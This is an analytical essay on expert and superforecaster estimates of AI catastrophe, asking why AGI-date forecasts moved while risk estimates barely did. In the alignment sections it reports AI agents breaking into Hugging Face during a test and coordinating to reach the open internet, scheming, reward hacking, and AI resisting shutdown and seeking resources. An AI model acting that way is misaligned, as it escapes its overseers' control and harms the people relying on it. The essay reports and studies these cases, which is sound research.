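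None of these comparisons can show whether a person's risk estimate changes when their AGI date does. Imagine a researcher who thinks current methods are powerful and hard to control. She expects AGI in 2032 and gives it a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. Her colleague thinks the same methods are limited and easy to control, so he expects AGI in 2065 and puts the risk at 3%. The earlier date goes with the higher risk, even if both believe that the date itself doesn't affect the risk. If cheaper chips persuade the colleague that AGI will come in 2045, he has no reason to raise his risk estimate towards 30%, because he still thinks the technology is easy to control.

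A weak correlation can also hide a real effect. Suppose people join the AI safety field if they think AGI is either very near or very dangerous. Those in the field who expect AGI later would then mostly be people who see a lot of danger, since otherwise they wouldn't have joined. That would weaken the link between early dates and high risk among safety leaders, even if the link is strong among researchers in general.

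Only repeated answers from the same people could separate these possibilities, and LEAP could provide them. The Forecasting Research Institute has already compared its panellists' answers about AI's overall impact by 2040 with those from about nine months earlier. On a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the institute repeats its questions on AGI dates and catastrophe, it can check whether the panellists who move their dates earlier also raise their risk estimates.

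## What has news since 2022 shown about the difficulty of alignment?

News since 2022 has shown much more about how fast AI is improving than about how hard alignment is. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If alignment is hard, AGI will be more dangerous whenever it arrives. The news about alignment is mixed. Language models have become good at following instructions, but in 2026 AI agents broke out of their test environments.

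Researchers could therefore have followed the news closely and changed their AGI dates without changing their estimates of the risk of catastrophe if AGI is built. Perhaps most of the news was irrelevant to that risk, or the reassuring and alarming news roughly cancelled out.

### How news can change a date and leave the risk alone

A researcher might give a 25% chance that alignment is hard, and put the risk of catastrophe from AGI at 17% if it is hard and 1% if it is easy. Her estimate of the risk given AGI is then 0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 1%, or 5%.

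Then an AI system performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. How much this should change her mind about a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. She might have given such a result a 60% chance if AGI is coming by 2040 and a 20% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 3, so her odds of AGI by 2040 triple. But if she thinks the result was equally likely whether alignment is easy or hard, the ratio for that question is 1, and her conditional risk stays at 5%.

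The table shows how other news might affect her, with invented ratios.

| News | Likelihood ratio, hard against easy | Chance that alignment is hard | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does well on a benchmark | 1 | 25% | 5% |
| AI agents break out of a test | 2 | 40% | 7.4% |
| AI models follow instructions well | 0.5 | 14% | 3.3% |
| Both the breakout and the good behaviour | 1 | 25% | 5% |

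To double her estimate of the conditional risk to 10%, she would need to see news that was almost four times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy.

Most benchmark results have at least some bearing on the risk of AI catastrophe. When a language model does well in mathematics, AGI looks more likely to come from language models, which may be easier or harder to align than other systems. AGI may also be more dangerous if it arrives earlier, because there would be less time to prepare. But both effects are indirect, and a researcher could easily ignore them.

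### A debate about what would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what news would change their view of AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants, half sceptical about AI risk and half concerned. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

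For eight weeks the participants read, argued on an online forum and had fortnightly one-to-one calls with someone from the other side. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view and then help look for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The researchers and participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four questions.

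The concerned group and the sceptics ended almost as far apart as they had started. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an almost total collapse lasting at least a million years. Unlike ESPAI's definition, this excluded a permanent loss of power in which most people survive. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, because in a final survey each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

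For each crux, participants estimated the risk if the event happened, and the researchers calculated what their other answers implied if it didn't. These are the medians for some of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
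| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |

The answers are good evidence that forecasters consider most capability news irrelevant to the risk. The median participant in either group would learn nothing about the risk from faster economic growth, or from AI systems that write published review articles and bestselling apps on their own. Solving new mathematics problems would make little difference. OpenAI has since published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of manuscripts that Klainerman cites. If the collection satisfies the 2023 question,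 the participants' answers imply that it should hardly affect their estimates.

If there were an agreed theoretical solution to alignment, the concerned group's median risk estimate would be 2% instead of 24%. The median sceptic's estimate would not change, because the sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments about AI or in the people who make them.

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how informative each question was, taking into account how likely each answer was. On their scale, 100% means learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. By this measure, no single piece of news before 2030 was likely to settle much for anyone. The concerned group's most informative question, about alignment researchers changing their minds, scored 2.4% for the group's median member. The sceptics' most informative question, about superforecasters changing their minds, scored 1.2%.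 Using each person's own best question instead, the medians are about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

The most promising question for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair, one from each group, learning the answer would be expected to narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Much of that narrowing would come from the concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if several years passed without such a finding.

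### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about danger

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by this chance gives the risk if such AI is developed, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Almost all of the gap between their final estimates therefore comes from this conditional risk, so a benchmark result that makes powerful AI look closer can do little to narrow it.

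The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within a thousand years.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They thought that some important tasks would need humans for a long time, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that companies and governments might choose not to deploy powerful systems.

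The date that matters most to the sceptics may be when AI becomes dominant, which they expect long after it can match people at most mental work. A sceptic who moved that date from 2450 to 2080 would have a strong reason to raise her estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe this century. But the forecasts that moved after 2022 were of when AI would match people, which most of the sceptics already expected by 2100.

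Participants did split on one question in a way that could leave a group's median unchanged even as its members changed their minds. The researchers asked how growth of more than 15% in the world economy in some year before 2070 would affect their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 participants said they would raise their estimates, eight said they would lower them and four said it would make no difference. Each of the two groups of participants included people who would move in either direction. Some argued that such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that more dangerous AI was coming.

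These conditional answers are shaky, as the participants stressed. In one hypothetical scenario, AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk in that scenario was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of the same question.

### Did the forecasters who worried most foresee AI progress best?

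If worried forecasters had predicted AI progress better than their calmer colleagues, each surprising benchmark result would have been some evidence that they were right about the danger too. The institute was able to check this in 2025, when 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned in 2022 to what actually happened:

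| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance in the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is some reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress.

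But experts in the tournament were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, which made their forecasts less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better results on AI may be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

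The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts as groups were about equally accurate overall.

This is a fairly weak test of whether people who understand AI better fear it more, because the accuracy scores also cover nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so a simple rule that predicted no change did better than individual forecasters. Still, the benchmark results would not have helped an onlooker decide whose view of the risk to trust.

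### What AI researchers say about alignment

ESPAI is a more direct measure because it includes questions about the alignment problem itself. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then say how important this problem is, how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI.

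In 2023, 54% of the researchers surveyed called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder or much harder than other AI problems. They didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022. In both rounds, researchers rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than those surveyed in 2016 had.

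Views on alignment and AGI dates therefore changed at different times. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers came to see alignment as harder, but their forecast date for HLMI moved by only a year or two. Between 2022 and 2023, that date moved by 12 or 13 years, while their view of alignment stayed about the same. This would be hard to explain if researchers treated news about capabilities as news about alignment.

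The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority also rose mostly before the 2022 survey, from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and then only to 70% in 2023. With 263 answers in 2022, chance alone could easily account for the increase of two percentage points between 2022 and 2023.

The question about difficulty is an imperfect measure of danger because it compares alignment with other AI problems. If alignment and those other problems had become easier at the same rate, the answers wouldn't have changed. The unchanged answers are better evidence that researchers learned nothing dramatic about alignment in 2023 than that they learned nothing at all.

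Between those rounds, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell, but the mean for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly. If researchers had come to think alignment easier, they should have given more weight to extremely good outcomes. They moved towards the middle of the scale instead, perhaps because they expected HLMI to have less extreme effects of any kind.

Researchers may also have expected some of the bad news. In 2023, 61% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of a typical leading AI system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices. Someone who already expects AI systems to be opaque has little reason to conclude that alignment is harder than she thought when opaque systems arrive.

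Many of the concerned participants in the institute's debate worry about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group gave a 65% chance that, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models doing such things in different domains. Yet their median risk estimate was 21% whether or not this happened. One of them wrote that the behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate".

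### Signs that alignment is easier or harder

Like Forethought, optimists are reassured that developers train language models on human writing. The resulting systems can follow instructions and usually interpret them as intended. One sceptic in the 2023 debate argued that superintelligent systems would descend from models like these and would "grow up" with human values. Another, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Dean, argued that deception takes effort, so a deceptive system would probably perform worse than an honest one, and people would catch it before it became dangerously capable.

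The concerned side replied that a system can behave like a human without working like one inside. A participant with the alias Stella gave the example of a person who predicts what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. Similarly, an AI could imitate people well in situations that resemble its training data but act very differently in new ones.

On Dean's view, today's models are much more likely to behave well if alignment is easy than if it is hard. Stella's view implies that they are only slightly more likely to, because if alignment is hard, the trouble would only appear later. Two people can therefore see the same well-behaved model and disagree about whether it should reassure them.

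People can disagree in the same way about what bad behaviour shows. Dean mentioned programs that learned to stand still in a Mario game because that was the easiest way to reduce a badly defined penalty. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Dean took the example to show that such behaviour makes systems less useful, which gives developers a reason to get rid of it. But the example is also a simple case of Russell's problem, and a more capable system might find a trick that its developers don't notice.

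Insider.gr, reporting on the Bloomberg article, says that AI models had shown a tendency to scheme before 2026, but that people who predicted disaster seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

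In 2023, the sceptics generally said that theory didn't persuade them but real demonstrations would, so they should take these incidents seriously. One of the project's cruxes is whether, by 2030, a developer will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour, which includes autonomous hacking. The Hugging Face break-in probably counts as power-seeking behaviour, but stopping a test may not count as disabling the system.

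If the full event happened, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, compared with 0.12% if it didn't. The concerned group's figures are 30% and 18%. The odds of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 1.7 for the sceptics and 2.0 for the concerned group, so both would treat the event as evidence of similar strength. But the sceptics' estimate would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which few surveys could detect.

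The concerned participants disagreed more about what it would mean to find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Others would be a little relieved, because evaluators would have spotted the abilities in time for people to react. The Hugging Face incident offers little such relief, because the people running the test didn't know what their models were doing.

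Critics in 2026 questioned the step from hacking to killing everyone. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology. He said that building a deadly virus requires the right sequence, temperature and environment at every stage, and that one mistake ruins the attempt. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that scientific claims must be open to disproof. But Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project found it easy to imagine a smarter AI tricking a human into making and releasing a virus.

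The break-ins do little to settle this dispute, because the sceptics of 2023 also relied heavily on the difficulty of killing everyone. A sceptic can accept that AI agents are harder to control than she expected and still keep her estimate of extinction very low. Progress in weapons would have impressed the sceptics more. If superforecasters came to think it more than 90% likely that a technology capable of human extinction will exist by 2100, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would be 0.75% instead of 0.19%.

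Recent statements have begun to point towards a "no" on the question about the five alignment researchers, which would worry the concerned group. The question will resolve as "yes" if at least three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah say by 2030 that their estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 has halved. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Soares told Scripps News that he considers the death of everyone on the planet the most likely outcome. Neither gave a probability, and both could still report a halved estimate by 2030. If neither does, the question will resolve as "yes" only if the other three all do.

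### The expected response

Risk forecasts include a guess about what governments and companies will do. If faster progress alarms them into acting, the extra protection may offset the extra danger from earlier AGI.

In the 2023 debate, held just after GPT-4 came out, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their risk estimates during the project and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave the policy response as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public concern had made coordination and a slowdown of research seem more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after coming to expect regulation in at least the EU and the United States. This is evidence from only three people, but all three became less worried despite the recent run of capability news.

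A modest improvement in society's response can cancel the effect of an earlier AGI date. If the earlier date raises the risk by a third, but the chance that society responds inadequately falls from 40% to 30%, the risk is unchanged (4/3 × 3/4 = 1).

Forecasters are not good at predicting how policies will affect their own estimates. The concerned group's median was 21% with or without a US law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed, and most of the other policies in the study made only a modest difference. An enforced international pause of at least six months was an exception, with a median of 9% if it happened and 22% if it didn't. Yet some members of the group changed their estimates a lot within weeks because policymakers were paying attention. A new law can also be a bad sign if governments pass it only because AI has become frightening.

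LEAP's forecasters drew different conclusions about government restrictions from Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected early restrictions took the decision as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who expected late restrictions argued that such voluntary restraint takes the place of government action. They also thought that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not what a company does before releasing it.

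Few estimates separate the danger of AI from the expected response to it. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* does, although its threshold for catastrophe is low. According to IDM, the experts still put all 24 risks above 5% even with cost-effective precautions, so they didn't expect those precautions to remove the danger.

Individual warnings can also depend on how people respond to the risk. Klainerman cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thinks a slowdown is likely, his overall estimate could be much lower. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave an estimate of about 50% with no time limit.

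The incidents of 2026 increased the pressure for a response. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing the company's development, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown and independent evaluation of models. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A forecaster who expects these calls to succeed might see the break-ins as bad news about alignment but leave her overall estimate of catastrophe unchanged.

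More spending on safety research would have the same offsetting effect if forecasters expected it to work. In 2023, 70% of researchers in ESPAI wanted such research to have a higher priority, but that figure doesn't measure how many expected this to happen.

### Telling irrelevant news from news that cancels out

If the news had no bearing on conditional risk, individual researchers should have kept their estimates of it the same. If they disagreed about whether the news was good or bad, some should have raised their estimates and others lowered them, which should have widened the spread of answers.

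A researcher could also have given both kinds of news equal weight and ended up with the same estimate as before. A colleague who thought all the news irrelevant would not have changed her estimate either. To distinguish the two, someone would have to ask them how much each event had changed their minds.

Some participants in the 2023 debate did change their estimates. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error, while every change in the concerned group was downward. But the range of answers narrowed. The concerned group's estimates went from 4–65% to 2.4–55%, and the highest estimate among the sceptics fell from 3% to 2%. That doesn't look like a field becoming more polarized, although eight weeks of structured discussion with the other side may have different effects from several years of news.

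ESPAI's spread is harder to interpret. By Hanania's quartiles for December 2024, the middle half of the answers on extinction ran from 1% to 25%, a spread of 24 percentage points, up from 19 in 2023. But the spread in points would grow even if everyone responded to alarming news in the same way. If the news doubled everyone's odds, an estimate of 1% would rise to 2% and an estimate of 12% would rise to 21%.

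The median and the upper quartile both rose, which looks more like a general increase in concern than a split into optimists and pessimists. A split should also have reduced the lower quartile, but if the upper quartile was 20% in 2023, the lower one was already 1%, the same as in 2024. This interpretation is uncertain because the sample changed between rounds.

The Forecasting Research Institute could run a better test with LEAP, which surveys the same people repeatedly. It could ask them how likely a catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in a fixed year, such as 2040, and repeat the question after major events. With the year fixed, changes in when they expect AGI would not affect their answers. Asking for their reasons would also show whether good and bad news had cancelled out.

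## Do forecasters hold on to earlier or round numbers?

Many forecasters choose round numbers, which largely explains why ESPAI's median risk estimate stayed at 5% until 2023 and then rose to 10%. There is much less evidence that they repeat their own earlier answers, because most respondents in each ESPAI round are new. Neither habit explains why the mean risk estimate rose so little while AGI dates moved so far.

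Anchoring means staying too close to a number one has already given or seen, but people use the word for several habits. A forecaster may repeat her last answer, copy a figure she has read, or pick a familiar round number such as 5% because she has nothing more exact in mind. If many forecasters copy the same well-known figure, their answers should move closer together. Forecasters can pick round numbers without having an earlier answer or a well-known figure to follow, and their answers then cluster at a few values that may be far apart.

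| Source | Repeating one's own answer | Copying a known figure | Choosing a round number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Rarely, as most respondents are new | Possible since the 2016 results came out | Yes |
| Metaculus | Yes, users can leave a forecast standing | Yes, if they can see the community's figure | Possible |
| XPT | Yes, from one stage to the next | Yes, participants discussed their forecasts | Possible |
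| LEAP | Yes, once the institute repeats a question | Possible | Possible |
| Harvard event | Yes, about an hour later | Possible | No, people chose from seven ranges |

### Do people repeat themselves?

Even if everyone who took part in ESPAI in 2022 had taken part again in 2023, they would have made up only 27% of that year's sample. The true share must be far lower, since most people invited to a survey don't respond.

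Few of the respondents probably had a settled view to defend. AI Impacts found that only about 10% of the 2023 respondents were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and that the median was 5% both overall and among those who had hardly thought about the subject. Some of that group may not have remembered thinking about it at all, which is the survey's example of "very little" thought, so they were unlikely to be holding on to an earlier answer.

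December 2024 was the round in which the median moved, even though more people could have been returning that time, because the round followed a much larger one and drew on the same six venues.

Old answers could matter more on Metaculus, where a forecast stands until the user changes it. The Metaculus AGI date still moved, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. If some users left old forecasts unchanged, active users probably moved theirs by more than eight years. Because Metaculus has no usable series for AI catastrophe, stale forecasts there can't have caused the contrast between dates and risks.

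Repetition of earlier answers is hardest to rule out among the superforecasters. Some of them may have taken part in both the XPT and LEAP and remembered what they said in 2022. That would fit their nearly unchanged estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100, but not the tenfold rise in their estimate for 2030.

### Do people copy published figures?

The first ESPAI paper reported a 5% median for "extremely bad" outcomes, and according to AI Impacts it was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues asked the researchers in their own survey about the same five outcomes, and Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. The researchers in the later survey evidently didn't hold on to the earlier figure, even though the paper was well known. This test is imperfect, because the 2016 paper's abstract was entirely about dates, and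 many people who had heard of the paper may never have seen its risk figure.

By 2024, respondents were much more likely to have seen the 5% figure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes that January's headlines as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. If respondents had copied that number in December 2024, the median should have stayed the same, but it rose to 10%. Copying may still have kept it from rising further. Some respondents could also have copied a different number from the paper behind the headlines, whose abstract said that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance.

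AI systems' answers might show what heavy copying looks like. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models ESPAI's general extinction question, word for word, and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered it in 2023.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
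| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 4.6 points |

Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models' answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, further shaped by how developers trained the models to behave. Newer models' answers are also closer together than those of older models. The researchers' answers are five times as spread out as the models'. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which smooths out some of the variation and exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the difference is still too large for most of the researchers to have been copying the same figure.

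The models' 10% isn't a direct copy of the researchers' 5%. Kauk's model-based estimate rises with price, from 7% for a typical model at the bottom of the price range to 13.2% for one at the top. Chatbots may become a problem for future surveys, since a respondent who asks one before answering will probably get a number close to 10%.

### How round numbers move a median

Suppose 100 researchers answer the extinction question, and 28 say 1% or less, 24 say 5%, 20 say 10% and 28 say something higher. The median is 5%, because the 50th and 51st answers are both 5%. If four of the people who said 5% change their answer to 10%, only 48 answers are left at 5% or below, so the 50th and 51st are both 10% and the median doubles. The mean rises by 0.2 percentage points (four people times five points, divided by 100).

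ESPAI's real answers follow much the same pattern. The median on each question depends almost entirely on whether just over or just under half of respondents gave at least 10%.

| ESPAI question | Round | Share giving at least 10% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | 2022 | 48% | 5% | 14% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | 2023 | 38% | 5% | 9% |
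| Extinction or similar, general | 2023 | 47% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar, through inability to control AI | 2023 | 51% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 2023 | 41% | 5% | 14.4% |
| The three extinction questions combined | December 2024 | 51% | at least 10% | 18.2% |

The 2023 medians now look much less inconsistent. The median for the question about losing control of AI was twice that for the general question, but the shares behind those medians were 51% and 47%. The means also differ, so the wording probably had some effect, but much less than a doubling.

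The weighted average share for the three extinction questions rose from 46.5% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. So a net change of four or five people in every hundred was enough to double the median on the general question in December 2024, as in the invented sample.

But clustering explains only part of the change. The mean on the general question rose by 2.1 points, ten times as much as in the invented sample, so the 2024 respondents must also have included more people with high estimates, or people whose high estimates were higher. The mean for the three questions combined rose by about 1.6 points. With answers as spread out as Kauk found, two random samples of these sizes would typically differ by about 0.7 points. The rise is about twice that, so it is probably real, though chance or the lower response rate could also explain it.

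Clustering can also keep a median from moving, as the first two rows of the table show. In 2023, 58% of researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least 10%. The other 20% answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and the median was in this group. For the median to leave that range, at least eight in every hundred researchers would have had to drop below 5%, or about twelve would have had to move up to 10% or more.

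The 2022 median came much closer to being a different number. Of the 559 answers, 48% were 10% or higher. If about a dozen more respondents had said 10%, AI Impacts would have reported a median of 10% in 2022 and 5% in 2023. Researchers would have appeared to halve their estimate of the danger in the same year that their HLMI date came forward by 13 years. The steady 5% across three rounds is therefore poor evidence that researchers were holding on to an earlier or round number.

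### Can rounding hide a small change?

The forum thread and the Metaculus question from 2022 suggest that an earlier AGI date should raise a researcher's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe from 5% to between 6% and 8%. If she only uses numbers like 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, she will keep saying 5% until her private estimate passes about 7.5%.

Rounding can also exaggerate a change, though. A colleague whose private estimate is 6% also says 5%, but if his estimate rises by a third to 8%, he says 10%. Over hundreds of people, the understated and exaggerated changes roughly cancel, so the mean should still reflect the shift. The mean answer to the general question rose from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023. If every estimate had risen by a third, it would have reached about 21%.

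Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 149 people answered the general question in 2022. If their answers were as spread out as those in 2023, the 2022 mean could easily be two points too high or too low. A modest rise may therefore have gone undetected in 2023, but a rise of a third is unlikely to have been missed.

Forecasters also round their dates. In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski examined, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was exactly 20 years. But AI Impacts gets its published date by averaging everyone's curves, so a few people switching from 30 years to 20 move it by only a fraction of a year. Its headline risk figure is a median, which isn't smoothed in this way. As a result, the dates appear to move smoothly, while the risks appear stuck and then jump.

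Repeating a familiar number of years also doesn't explain why the HLMI date moved earlier. If forecasters always say AGI is "20 years away", their predicted date moves one year later every year.

The middle 90% of researchers' answers in 2023 started at 0%, so at least roughly one researcher in twenty gave zero, the most extreme round number, or something very close to it. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT's extinction forecasts, finds that exact zeros made up between 3% and 6% of the answers, depending on the question, and that most of them came from superforecasters. Taken literally, an estimate of zero can never rise, because evidence multiplies the odds and any multiple of zero is zero. Presumably most of these people meant "too small to bother with". Such an estimate could grow a hundredfold without affecting a median.

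### Does the answer format produce the number?

An experiment in the main report on the XPT, Karger's *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), suggests that some people's percentages mean very little. Researchers asked college graduates, not the tournament's superforecasters or experts, to estimate the risk of AI causing extinction. When the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1-in-X", the estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than when they asked for a percentage. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

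AI Impacts has argued against the suggestion that its respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels she has to enter a whole number, would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. And if 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. AI Impacts accepts that tiny fractions would better represent many of the 0% and 1% answers, but changing those would not affect the median and would barely change the mean.

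It also says that there appears to be only one such result, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. If careful thought lowered people's estimates to one in millions, those who had thought most about AI's social impact should give the lowest estimates, but in ESPAI they gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

This last argument is the weakest, since people who find AI frightening have more reason to think about it. The point about 5% is much better, and the forecasts of the XPT's superforecasters support it. They are used to small probabilities and still gave a median of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, for extinction from AI by 2100. That is well below the researchers' 5% but far above 1 in 20 million.

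The experiment is also hard to interpret because it changed the answer format and gave examples at the same time. The 1-in-X format makes a very small number as easy to write as a large one, but the examples give people new numbers to stay close to. Someone who has just read about lightning may feel that extinction should be even rarer, so the low answers may themselves result from anchoring.

Grace and colleagues allow that a similar effect might exist among AI researchers, though they think technical training may protect them. If the effect does exist, the true level of concern could be far from 5%. But it wouldn't explain why the estimates did or didn't change, since AI Impacts has used the same format throughout.

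### How far do arguments move people?

The XPT is the best evidence that people keep to their risk estimates under pressure. It brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Yet after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's estimates. The institute that ran the XPT held a smaller debate in 2023, with much the same result.

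A reasonable person could also have held to their forecast during the tournament, so doing so isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. Anyone who already knew the arguments learned little from hearing them again. Superforecasters could discount the specialists' views because they thought specialists had chosen their field out of worry, and specialists could discount the superforecasters' views because they thought superforecasters didn't understand the technology. The tournament tested whether people respond to each other, not whether they respond to events, and it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

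An audience with less experience of the subject changed its views more readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports polls taken before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. A moderator then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 could be matched across the two polls.

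Their mean estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. 29 people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed put. The result depended heavily on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
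| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

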